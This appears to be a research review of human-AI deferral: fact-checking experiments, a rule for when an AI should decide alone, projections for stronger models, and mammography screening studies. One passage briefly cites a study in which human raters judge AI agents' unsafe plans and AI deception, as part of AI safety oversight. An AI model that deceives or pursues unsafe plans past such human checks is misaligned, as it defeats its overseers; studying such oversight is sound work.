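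Two follow-ups to the fact-checking study, both led by Jain, also tried showing several answers. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the AI's suggestion was right. Where it was wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, which doesn't help the team because the AI would have given those answers anyway.

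Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a larger version of this problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at deception. One form of help showed up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. Majority votes with this help were about as accurate overall as votes without it (61.7% against 62.5%). But on the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, which are the only ones where a person can improve on the AI, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without it. Raters seldom found the right answer when the first candidate was wrong and another was right. On a set of questions about lying by AI systems, they did so in only 11% of such cases where they chose from the list.

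On one set of factual questions, the candidate answers cut people's accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant that wrote them couldn't search the web, so raters saw reasons it had produced from memory. The help that worked in Jain and colleagues' second wave was nearly the opposite, since raters saw quotations from real web pages and no answer. But the two experiments used different questions and models, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between forms of help don't establish cause and effect.

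### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues opened the evidence condition to everyone in their pool to get enough ratings for a majority vote, and 264 people took part. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted vote in the first wave. Team accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, which is 3.6 points above the AI alone. The whole two-point increase came from better verdicts on the 280 deferred sentences, since accuracy on the sentences the AI answered was unchanged.

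But these raters differed from the first group in experience as well as in the help they received. The pool included people who had taken part in the earlier waves and had become better at checking facts. A third wave, with four groups averaging about 470 people each, showed this improvement. In the group that again worked without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the deferred sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% in the second wave.

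With these more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped. Using majority votes, team accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. This comparison is fairer than 91.3% against 89.3%, because both groups of raters were experienced and worked in the same period. The result suggests that practice accounted for much of the earlier increase. The number of votes may also matter, since the third wave had only about 3.6 ratings per sentence.

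The fullest form of help, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The team's accuracy of 88.9% was still slightly higher than that of the AI alone, but it would have been higher if the AI had deferred without comment. An organization that tested this help on new raters and kept using it could make its experienced raters less accurate.

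Practice also reduced the number of raters that deferral needed. In the third wave, the team was right on 89.7% of sentences with a single unassisted rater for each deferred sentence, slightly better than the first wave achieved with five or six. Practised people were still less accurate than the AI overall, even by majority vote (85.8% against 87.7%), so the team's accuracy still depended on which sentences the AI deferred to them.

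Practice may not have caused all of the improvement, because people who come back for a third round of fact-checking may be keener or more able than those who don't. Jain and colleagues think experience was important, including experience from similar tasks for other teams at the company. Either way, results from one group of raters may not carry over to another.

### Would the gain hold up elsewhere?

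Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same 1,918 sentences on which they measured the result. This tends to exaggerate the gain, because the threshold that performs best on one set of sentences does so partly by chance. The net improvement was only about 31 sentences, so even a small effect of chance could matter. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another, and Jain and colleagues list not doing so as a key limitation.

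Some evidence suggests the gain wasn't just luck. The later waves kept the 62% threshold but collected new human ratings, and the team again beat the AI alone. The exact threshold also made little difference. In the third wave, raising it to 70% changed the team's accuracy with unassisted majority votes from 90.3% to 90.4%. But every wave used the same sentences and the same AI verdicts, so none tested whether the gain would hold for new sentences.

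The follow-ups did use separate data, and their results were weaker. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on 40% of their questions and tested them on the rest, where deferral added the 0.4 points described earlier. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. On average, the team was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of its two members. This test favored deferral, because for each combination they counted whichever routing rule did best on the test items.

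In Shi and colleagues' study, people were 62.5% accurate and Sonnet was 65.3% accurate. Perfect routing would have reached 78.0%, so the teams had plenty of room to improve. But the models' confidence was only a moderate guide to their errors. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for Google's Gemini was 68%. Calibrating the scores more carefully didn't necessarily make them better for picking out errors.

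The original fact-checking AI had some advantages here, because the researchers had trained it for this one task and measured its confidence from dozens of complete fact-checks instead of asking it how sure it was. Repeated sampling alone isn't enough, since Shi and colleagues also tested agreement among five answers. The first experiment shows that a simple confidence threshold can work when the AI's accuracy drops sharply for cases below the threshold and people's accuracy drops less. The follow-ups show that this combination is hard to find across a wider range of tasks.

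### Larger gains in earlier experiments with pictures

Two earlier experiments on labelling pictures found larger gains from deferral. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, used 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each. The AI labelled 77.0% of the pictures correctly and people 71.7%. When the AI deferred every picture on which its confidence was below people's average accuracy, the team was right on 87.0%, close to the 89.9% that perfect routing would have reached. Only three of the 146 participants were so inaccurate that the AI would have done better without them.

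The researchers calculated the team's result afterwards, using labels the participants had given all 100 pictures without knowing which ones the AI would have deferred. The experiment therefore doesn't show how participants would have behaved if they had received only the deferred pictures, but it does show how much accuracy the team could gain. The AI and the participants often mislabelled different pictures, and the AI's confidence predicted its own errors well.

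Fügener and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which people chose which pictures to hand to the AI. These teams labeled 74.0% of pictures correctly, less than the AI alone. In a second experiment, participants who were given a rule to hand over any picture they weren't certain about more than doubled the share they handed over, so dislike of the AI didn't seem to be the problem. Their accuracy barely improved, because on the harder pictures their certainty had almost no relation to how likely people were to get the picture right. Even when the researchers applied the rule for them, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as letting the AI label everything.

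*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 196 participants labelled blurry, distorted photographs. An AI selected pictures for people to label, having learned when to defer from records of earlier human answers. The AI alone was right on 75.8% of the pictures and people on 67.1%, while the team reached 80.0%. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the pictures, a share similar to that in the fact-checking experiment, but the gain was more than twice as large.

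The difference comes from how accurate people were on the deferred cases. Hemmer and colleagues' participants were right on 84.5% of the deferred pictures, far more than on a random selection, while the AI would have been right on only 60%. Participants who didn't know that an AI had chosen their pictures did about equally well, at 83.7%. In the fact-checking experiment, people were less accurate on deferred sentences than on the rest. That experiment used a confidence threshold to defer the sentences that were hard for the AI, whereas Hemmer and colleagues' system also took account of what people were good at.

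## Which cases should the AI decide alone, and does that change as it improves?

An AI should decide a case alone if it would be more accurate than a person who has seen its estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky turned this idea into a rule and tested it on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the best arrangement deferred about 45% of statements to people and was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. With a much stronger model from 2026, they project that deferral would add only 0.4 points.

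### A rule based on how people use the AI's estimate

The rule applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true, so 70% of the statements with x = 0.7 are true. An AI that decides alone answers "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below. Its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.2, for example, it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time.

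V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing x. It can be higher than the AI's accuracy, because the person may know something relevant or look it up. It can also be lower, because the person may wrongly overrule the AI. The rule compares the two:

**the AI decides alone if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise defers**

Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, since they could always adopt its estimate. With such a person, the AI would have no reason to decide alone except to save time. The accuracy argument for letting the AI decide alone therefore depends on people making mistakes when they use its estimates. V(x) captures the combined effect of these mistakes, so applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether they come from overconfidence, lack of effort or something else.

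### The assumption behind the predictions

The AI could show people its exact estimate, a rough version of it, or nothing at all, and there are too many possibilities to test each one. Agarwal and colleagues predict the results from V(x) by assuming that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies. Suppose the AI says only that a statement belongs to a certain group, in which half the statements have x = 0.5 and half have x = 0.9. On average, 70% of the group is true, so the assumption implies that people will be as accurate as they are on statements with x = 0.7.

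The assumption can fail when the person and the AI have the same information. Suppose the AI is certain about every statement in a group, half of them true and half false, but reports only that 50% of the group is true. A person who knows exactly what the AI knows will still judge every statement correctly. If the AI instead reports 50% because that is its estimate for each statement, the same person can only guess, and will average 50% accuracy.

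Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the assumption typically fails when human and AI information overlap, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The overlap was modest in the fact-checking experiment. The correlation between the AI's estimates and the judgments of people who hadn't seen them was 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

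### Where people beat the AI, and where they didn't

The statements came from a public database of claims based on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. GPT-4o judged them without internet access, but the participants, recruited through Prolific, could search the web and had a link to a Google search beside each statement. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They saw the correct answer after each statement.

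In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI.

But people and the AI did well on different statements. At x = 0.5 the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. The rule therefore defers statements with x between 0.33 and 0.69, where the AI's confidence in its likelier answer is at most 67% to 69%. That cutoff is close to the 62% threshold in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but the deferral rate was about three times as high because GPT-4o without web search was uncertain much more often.

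Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when x was 0.5. This would have done little harm if they had then accepted the AI's answer, but they sometimes overruled it. The researchers later estimated that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly worse. The effect was clearest for statements the AI considered probably false (x below 0.25), where people's own information would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

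Other groups may respond more strongly. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people cut their effort so much that a less precise AI led to better results. Hiding some of the AI's information from people could improve accuracy in such a setting.

### Testing the predictions

The second stage, in September 2024, had 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The researchers had committed to naming these arrangements before the second stage, in an amendment to their registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The table compares the accuracy they predicted from the first stage with the accuracy they found.

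| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with uncertain statements deferred to people | Its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI, with uncertain statements deferred to people | No estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | Its estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
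| People decide everything | No estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides everything | – | – | about 73.3% |

Under deferral, participants judged only the deferred statements. The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the others from its calibrated probabilities.

Deferral with the estimate shown was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 6.0 points more accurate than unaided people, so the team achieved complementarity. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the estimate shown. Compared with that arrangement, letting the AI decide the confident cases cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to about 20, counting the statements the AI answered.

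The predictions were furthest off for people without AI help, who were right on 68.9% of statements rather than the predicted 67.3%. The assumption treats people who know only that about 65% of all statements are true as if they were judging statements with x = 0.65. But the AI is uncertain about statements with x = 0.65, whereas it is confident about many statements in the full set. Those statements are probably easier for people too, which would explain why unaided people did better than predicted.

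People who saw the estimate and decided every case also did worse in the second stage than in the first, possibly for reasons unrelated to the assumption. Because of these two differences, showing the estimate to people who decide every case added about 3.5 points rather than the predicted 6.2, so a designer who relied on the prediction would have considerably overestimated the value of AI advice.

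The prediction error matters less for deciding which cases to defer, because the cut-offs come from V(x), which the researchers measured directly with the estimate in view. The predictions for both kinds of deferral were also within 0.2 points of the results.

### Why showing the estimate added almost nothing

Showing people the AI's estimate on deferred statements raised team accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The AI is designed to defer on statements it is uncertain about, so its estimates for them provide little useful information. Someone who has just searched for a statement and found a page that seems to confirm it will seldom change their answer because the AI gives the statement a 45% or 60% chance of being true.

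The estimate is more informative near the cut-offs. At x = 0.69, for example, people who see it are right 69% of the time. But the AI alone is equally accurate, so deferring the statement doesn't improve accuracy. When the estimate is hidden, the AI can decide some of these borderline statements with little loss of accuracy. The best range for deferral then narrows to between 0.40 and 0.67, and the average human time per statement falls from 20 to 16 seconds.

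Combining the two sources in a more elaborate way would not have helped much either. The researchers built a statistical model from the AI's estimates and the probabilities that participants reported after seeing them. It was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% for the best deferral arrangement. This result applies to numerical estimates, and other kinds of help, such as the quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' second wave, may improve accuracy more.

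### How deferral changes what people expect

Deferral also gives people information about the cases they receive. In the arrangement without estimates, participants learned that 57% of the deferred statements were true, compared with about 65% of all statements. The difference is small because the AI had removed both the statements it considered clearly true and those it considered clearly false, leaving the ones in between. People who judged every statement without help were right on about 64% of these in-between statements. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the same accuracy for people who received only those statements.

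The change can be larger when the AI is allowed to give only one of the two answers, for example when it can declare statements true but must leave all others to a person. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the best such policy has the AI answer "true" whenever x is above 0.58. The remaining statements are much less likely to be true, so a reviewer who knows this should be readier to answer "false".

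Unaided participants who judged these remaining statements as part of the full set were right 61.2% of the time. If people adjust to the lower share of true statements in this subset, V(x) implies an accuracy of 65.3%. Standard methods of learning to defer treat a person's accuracy on a case as fixed, so they would use the 61.2% figure and could defer too few cases.

Nobody in the experiment worked under this one-sided policy, so the four-point difference is a prediction. It also depends on people knowing how the mix of cases has changed. The participants had this information because the screen showed a probability, but a reviewer at work might have to learn it from experience.

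### Why people made too little use of the AI

The participants followed the AI too little mainly because they overrated their own information. They were wrong 29% of the time when they reported being certain that a statement was false, and 16% of the time when they reported being certain that it was true. If people treat a weak search result as near-proof, even a reliable AI estimate won't change their minds.

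To separate this from distrust of the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each source. Each weight is an exponent on the odds, and a weight of 1 is about right if the two sources are independent. Participants gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8. So when their own information justified odds of 2 to 1, they treated it as about 3 to 1, and they treated odds of 2 to 1 from the AI as about 1.7 to 1.

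When people decided every case with the AI's estimate, correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it assumes everyone combines information the same way, so these two estimates are less reliable than the accuracy results.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in an earlier experiment with 227 radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* estimates that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, so they treated odds of 2 to 1 from the AI as about 1.2 to 1. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

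One possible explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method of estimating the weights, so expertise may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, neither group had much to gain from seeing the AI's estimate on deferred cases, because seeing an uncertain estimate made little difference to the fact-checkers and made the radiologists less accurate.

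A designer might try to make up for underuse by exaggerating the AI's confidence, such as by displaying 100% whenever x is at least 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, with people deciding every case, accuracy would be 74.7% if they took the displayed numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated estimates, because the exaggeration would hide useful differences between cases.

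### What a better AI does to the value of deferral

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to predict how deferral would work with a different AI. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and let it search the web. They combined its calibrated estimates with the V(x) they had measured in 2024. Because the cut-offs depend on people, they stay at 0.33 and 0.69, but far fewer statements fall between them.

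| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from deferral over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy if people decide everything with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |

The gain from deferring shrinks proportionally more than the deferral rate does. People's average advantage on a deferred statement falls from about five percentage points with GPT-4o to about three with Sol, because most statements Sol defers are close to a cut-off, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate. People therefore have to judge about 35 statements for each additional correct answer with Sol, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o.

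The case for having people decide everything also weakens as the AI improves. People who see GPT-4o's estimates would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people who see Sol's would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, because they would overrule many of its correct answers. They would still be much more accurate with Sol than with GPT-4o (83.0% against 74.1%), though their accuracy would rise by less than the AI's own.

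### How far to trust the projection

These figures are calculations, and no one has tested people with Sol's estimates. Even the 2.3-point gain for GPT-4o is a projection on the 5,000 statements, and the gain in the second-stage experiment was 1.6 points. The value of deferral may therefore fall by less than the table suggests, although the direction is clear.

Reusing the 2024 human data also assumes that people would do as well on Sol's uncertain statements as on GPT-4o's, which may be too optimistic. GPT-4o had no web access, so a participant could often settle an uncertain statement with a quick search. If Sol is still uncertain after searching, a person using Google may also have trouble finding the answer. Web search gives the AI the participants' main source of extra information, and this kind of overlap can make the assumption behind V(x) false.

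Sol's projected gain without web search was a little larger, at about 0.7 points, with 14.2% of statements deferred. Its probabilities are also somewhat noisy, because the researchers had to prompt Sol for a number and the number was often rounded. For GPT-4o, they could calculate the estimate from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false".

Some of Sol's apparent errors came from faulty labels in the database. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label. If those 20 are typical, Sol was wrong on about 5% of statements instead of 13.6%, though a sample this small gives only a rough figure. In a separate check of 50 random statements, they disagreed with three labels and couldn't settle three more. Faulty labels make it hard to measure a gain as small as 0.4 points, and some deferred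 statements may have no clear answer for a person to find.

The projected gain is the same size as the one Xu and colleagues measured with real people's answers. In their experiment, people's majority answer beat the AI on only one of the nine sets of questions, a 60-question test of spotting deception, where the majority was right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. They left one set of short factual questions out of the deferral tests because the AI was already right 98.3% of the time, which left too little to improve.

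### Whether people's contribution has to disappear

Amin and colleagues reach a more general conclusion with a mathematical model of a person taking advice from an AI. Each forms an estimate from a set of clues, and the person already has some of the AI's clues. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent and so counts the shared clues twice. If the person keeps making this mistake, a good enough AI will be more accurate alone than the person is with its help. This would never happen if the person combined the information perfectly.

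The turning point depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose the person's own clues are as informative as what was known about the question beforehand. In the model, how informative a set of clues is is measured by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors.

- At 45% overlap, AI help always makes the person more accurate. The AI alone becomes better still once its information is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's.
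- At 67% overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate. The assisted person beats both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI's precision is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's.
- At 85% overlap, the assisted person never beats both. The best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone once the AI is the more precise of the two.

The model compares ways of handling a whole task, so it doesn't rule out deferring a few cases that the AI finds hard. It also measures the size of errors in a numerical estimate, not the share of right answers.

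Both the model and the projection for Sol assume that people's use of AI stays the same, but people can improve, as Jain and colleagues' raters did between waves. If training brought a similar improvement of about seven points on the statements that Sol defers, team accuracy would rise by about one more point, more than twice the projected gain from deferral.

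## What has deferral done in medical imaging?

Deferral has performed well in simulations that use past medical scans. In one German simulation, an AI that deferred its uncertain breast scans found more cancers than a single radiologist and raised fewer false alarms, while clearing 63% of scans by itself. In most trials in clinics, radiologists still read every scan, so the best-known results come from arrangements other than deferral.

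Most of the evidence comes from mammography, the use of X-rays to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each scan and discuss doubtful cases with colleagues before recalling a woman for more tests. About 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. Studies measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose scans the readers flag, and specificity, the share of healthy women whose scans they clear.

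Under delegation, the AI decides the scans it is confident about. It can instead advise radiologists by labeling those scans, while they still read every scan. A third option is for the AI to give each scan a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it.

### Letting the AI decide the confident scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral with about 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. Their AI scores each scan, clears those below a lower cut-off as normal, flags those above an upper cut-off as suspicious, and defers the rest to a radiologist. The researchers chose the cut-offs on a separate set of scans. In their main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal scans scored below the upper one.

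On scans from two sites not used to develop the system, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The AI alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. With deferral, the AI and radiologist together reached 89.8% and 94.3%. The AI correctly cleared 63.0% of the scans, leaving a little over a third for the radiologist. Among 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, these figures would mean about 16 more cancers found and about 1,000 fewer false alarms than with the radiologist alone.

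An AI that was worse than the radiologist overall could still improve the team because its mistakes were concentrated in the middle of its score range. The AI scored a randomly chosen scan with cancer higher than a randomly chosen normal scan 95.1% of the time across all scans, and 98.2% of the time among the scans it was confident about.

The simulation compared deferral with a single radiologist, but the German programme uses two. The data also included only cancers that the programme had found, so the two readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation therefore suggests that deferral could improve one of the two readers, but it can't show an improvement on the whole programme or whether deferral would catch cancers that both readers missed. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study.

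### CoDoC and double reading

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) compared deferral with full double reading. The paper's system, CoDoC, leaves an existing diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small program that decides when to use the AI's answer. The program learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease in each past case.

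Suppose the AI would call a scan healthy. Deferring helps if the clinician would catch a cancer, and does harm if the clinician would raise a false alarm. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. For scans like this one, the rule amounts to:

**defer if λ × C > (1 − λ) × F**

C is the share of all cancers that have this score and that the clinician would catch. F is the share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician would wrongly flag. If C is 1% and F is 0.3% for a narrow band of scores, the system defers those scans when λ is 0.5 but not when λ is 0.2. A mirror-image rule covers scans that the AI would call cancer.

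Leibig and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on past scans. CoDoC first smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, so a few unusual cases have less influence. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large data sets, but CoDoC did better on an American data set with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main test used scans of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Doctors had confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The table shows the results when CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading.

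| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The English sensitivities are much lower than the German ones because the English test also included cancers found in the years after a scan, which makes it harder and more informative.

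When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures, although only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. It also cut human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

When set to find more cancers, CoDoC gained 3.4 percentage points of sensitivity and lost 1.0 point of specificity. The researchers considered this loss acceptable because it was within a five-point margin. But far more women in the test were healthy than had cancer, so for every 2,000 women, this version would find about one more cancer and raise about 20 more false alarms.

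CoDoC didn't improve every AI. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where the task was to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone for three of five commercial systems, but brought no clear gain for the two most accurate. The researchers then allowed an almost arbitrarily complicated deferral rule and tuned it on the test cases themselves, which should give an unrealistically good result, but it still barely beat those two AIs. The radiologists were less accurate than all five systems, and the scores of the best two were almost no help in predicting where a radiologist would do better.

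### What recorded decisions leave out

Both studies combined an AI's answers with decisions that radiologists had already made, and neither observed anyone working with the system. Google DeepMind describes the CoDoC research as "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

The missing observations matter most for the deferred scans, because radiologists might judge these scans differently if they read no others. In the German simulation, cancer was about as common among the deferred scans as among all scans, so radiologists would at least not have to adjust to a very different cancer rate.

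A simulation is more reliable for the scans that the AI decides, but it still assumes that future scans will resemble past ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past scans from the British health service. But when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted. A threshold that safely clears scans in one clinic may be too high or too low in another.

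### Labelling scans that radiologists still read

Radiologists in Germany later used Vara's system in routine screening, but as advice. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of the women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

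The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist but still read these scans. Another 1.5% scored high enough to trigger a "safety net", which the software used only after the radiologist had reached a verdict. If the radiologist judged the scan normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it. The remaining scans, with no tag or safety net, were the deferred cases.

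After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The safety net probably accounts for much of the increase. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

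Radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings, whereas Leibig and colleagues' simulation had assumed they would accept them all. This is the clearest difference between the simulated team and the real one. The rejections may have made the real team better or worse, depending on how many of those warnings pointed to cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

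The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds for scans with no tag and 99 seconds for scans that triggered the safety net. The study couldn't measure reading times without the AI, so these figures don't show how much time the tags saved. Scans that an AI tags as normal may be quicker to read even without the tag.

Radiologists found few cancers in the scans tagged as normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with such scans, and 20 of these women had cancer, a rate of 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged scans. In the other group, where radiologists read without the AI, they found 25 cancers among fewer normal-tagged scans, a rate of 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate in the AI group might mean that the tag made radiologists less alert, but the numbers are small and the two groups of scans weren't strictly comparable.

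Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared all the normal-tagged scans by itself. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the AI, and radiologists would have recalled 15.0% fewer women and had 56.7% fewer scans to read. This is another simulation of delegation, but it uses decisions that radiologists made with the AI's help on the other scans.

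### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI, and could see the normal tags before they decided. Some read the normal-tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI received more than its share of suspicious scans. These radiologists switched because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four views of a scan together, and because markings made in one program didn't display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

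The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to scans where the readers were about equally likely to use the AI or not, given who they were and whether the scan was tagged normal.

Before this adjustment, the detection rates were much closer (6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000), and radiologists recalled more women with the AI than without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The adjusted results held up in many checks, including one in which the researchers replaced the AI with a dummy treatment and found almost no effect, as expected.

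Some imbalance may remain, because the adjustment accounted only for whether a scan had a normal tag. Among the scans without one, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the other group scored high enough to trigger the safety net. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, though differences between sites could also explain this difference.

### Using a risk score to set the number of readers

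The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Half had ordinary double reading. For the other half, the AI gave each scan a risk score and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, which reduced the reading work by 44% (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*).

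Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It does rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set for judging the AI no worse than double reading.

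Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The rest comes from fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers is valuable if early treatment helps the women who have them, but some tumours would never have caused harm. Eisemann and colleagues raise the same concern about PRAIM, where much of the increase was in cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts.

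MASAI is strong evidence for AI-supported screening, but it didn't test deferral. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never made the final decision. The amount of human attention also depended on the AI's risk score, not its confidence. The scans with the highest risk scores got the most attention, even though the AI's confidence may have been high for some of them.

The trial also introduced two changes together, so their effects can't be separated. Most scans had one reader instead of two, and radiologists had help from the AI as they read. If anything, one reader would be expected to miss more cancers than two, so the extra detections probably came from the AI's help.

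### A trial in which the AI cleared scans alone

Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend treating AI as an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule. A Spanish trial, AITIC, instead tested an AI that cleared low-risk scans without any human reading. The trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

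The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10 and cleared those that scored 7 or below. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading without AI. This let the researchers compare both methods on the same women, and it meant that no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

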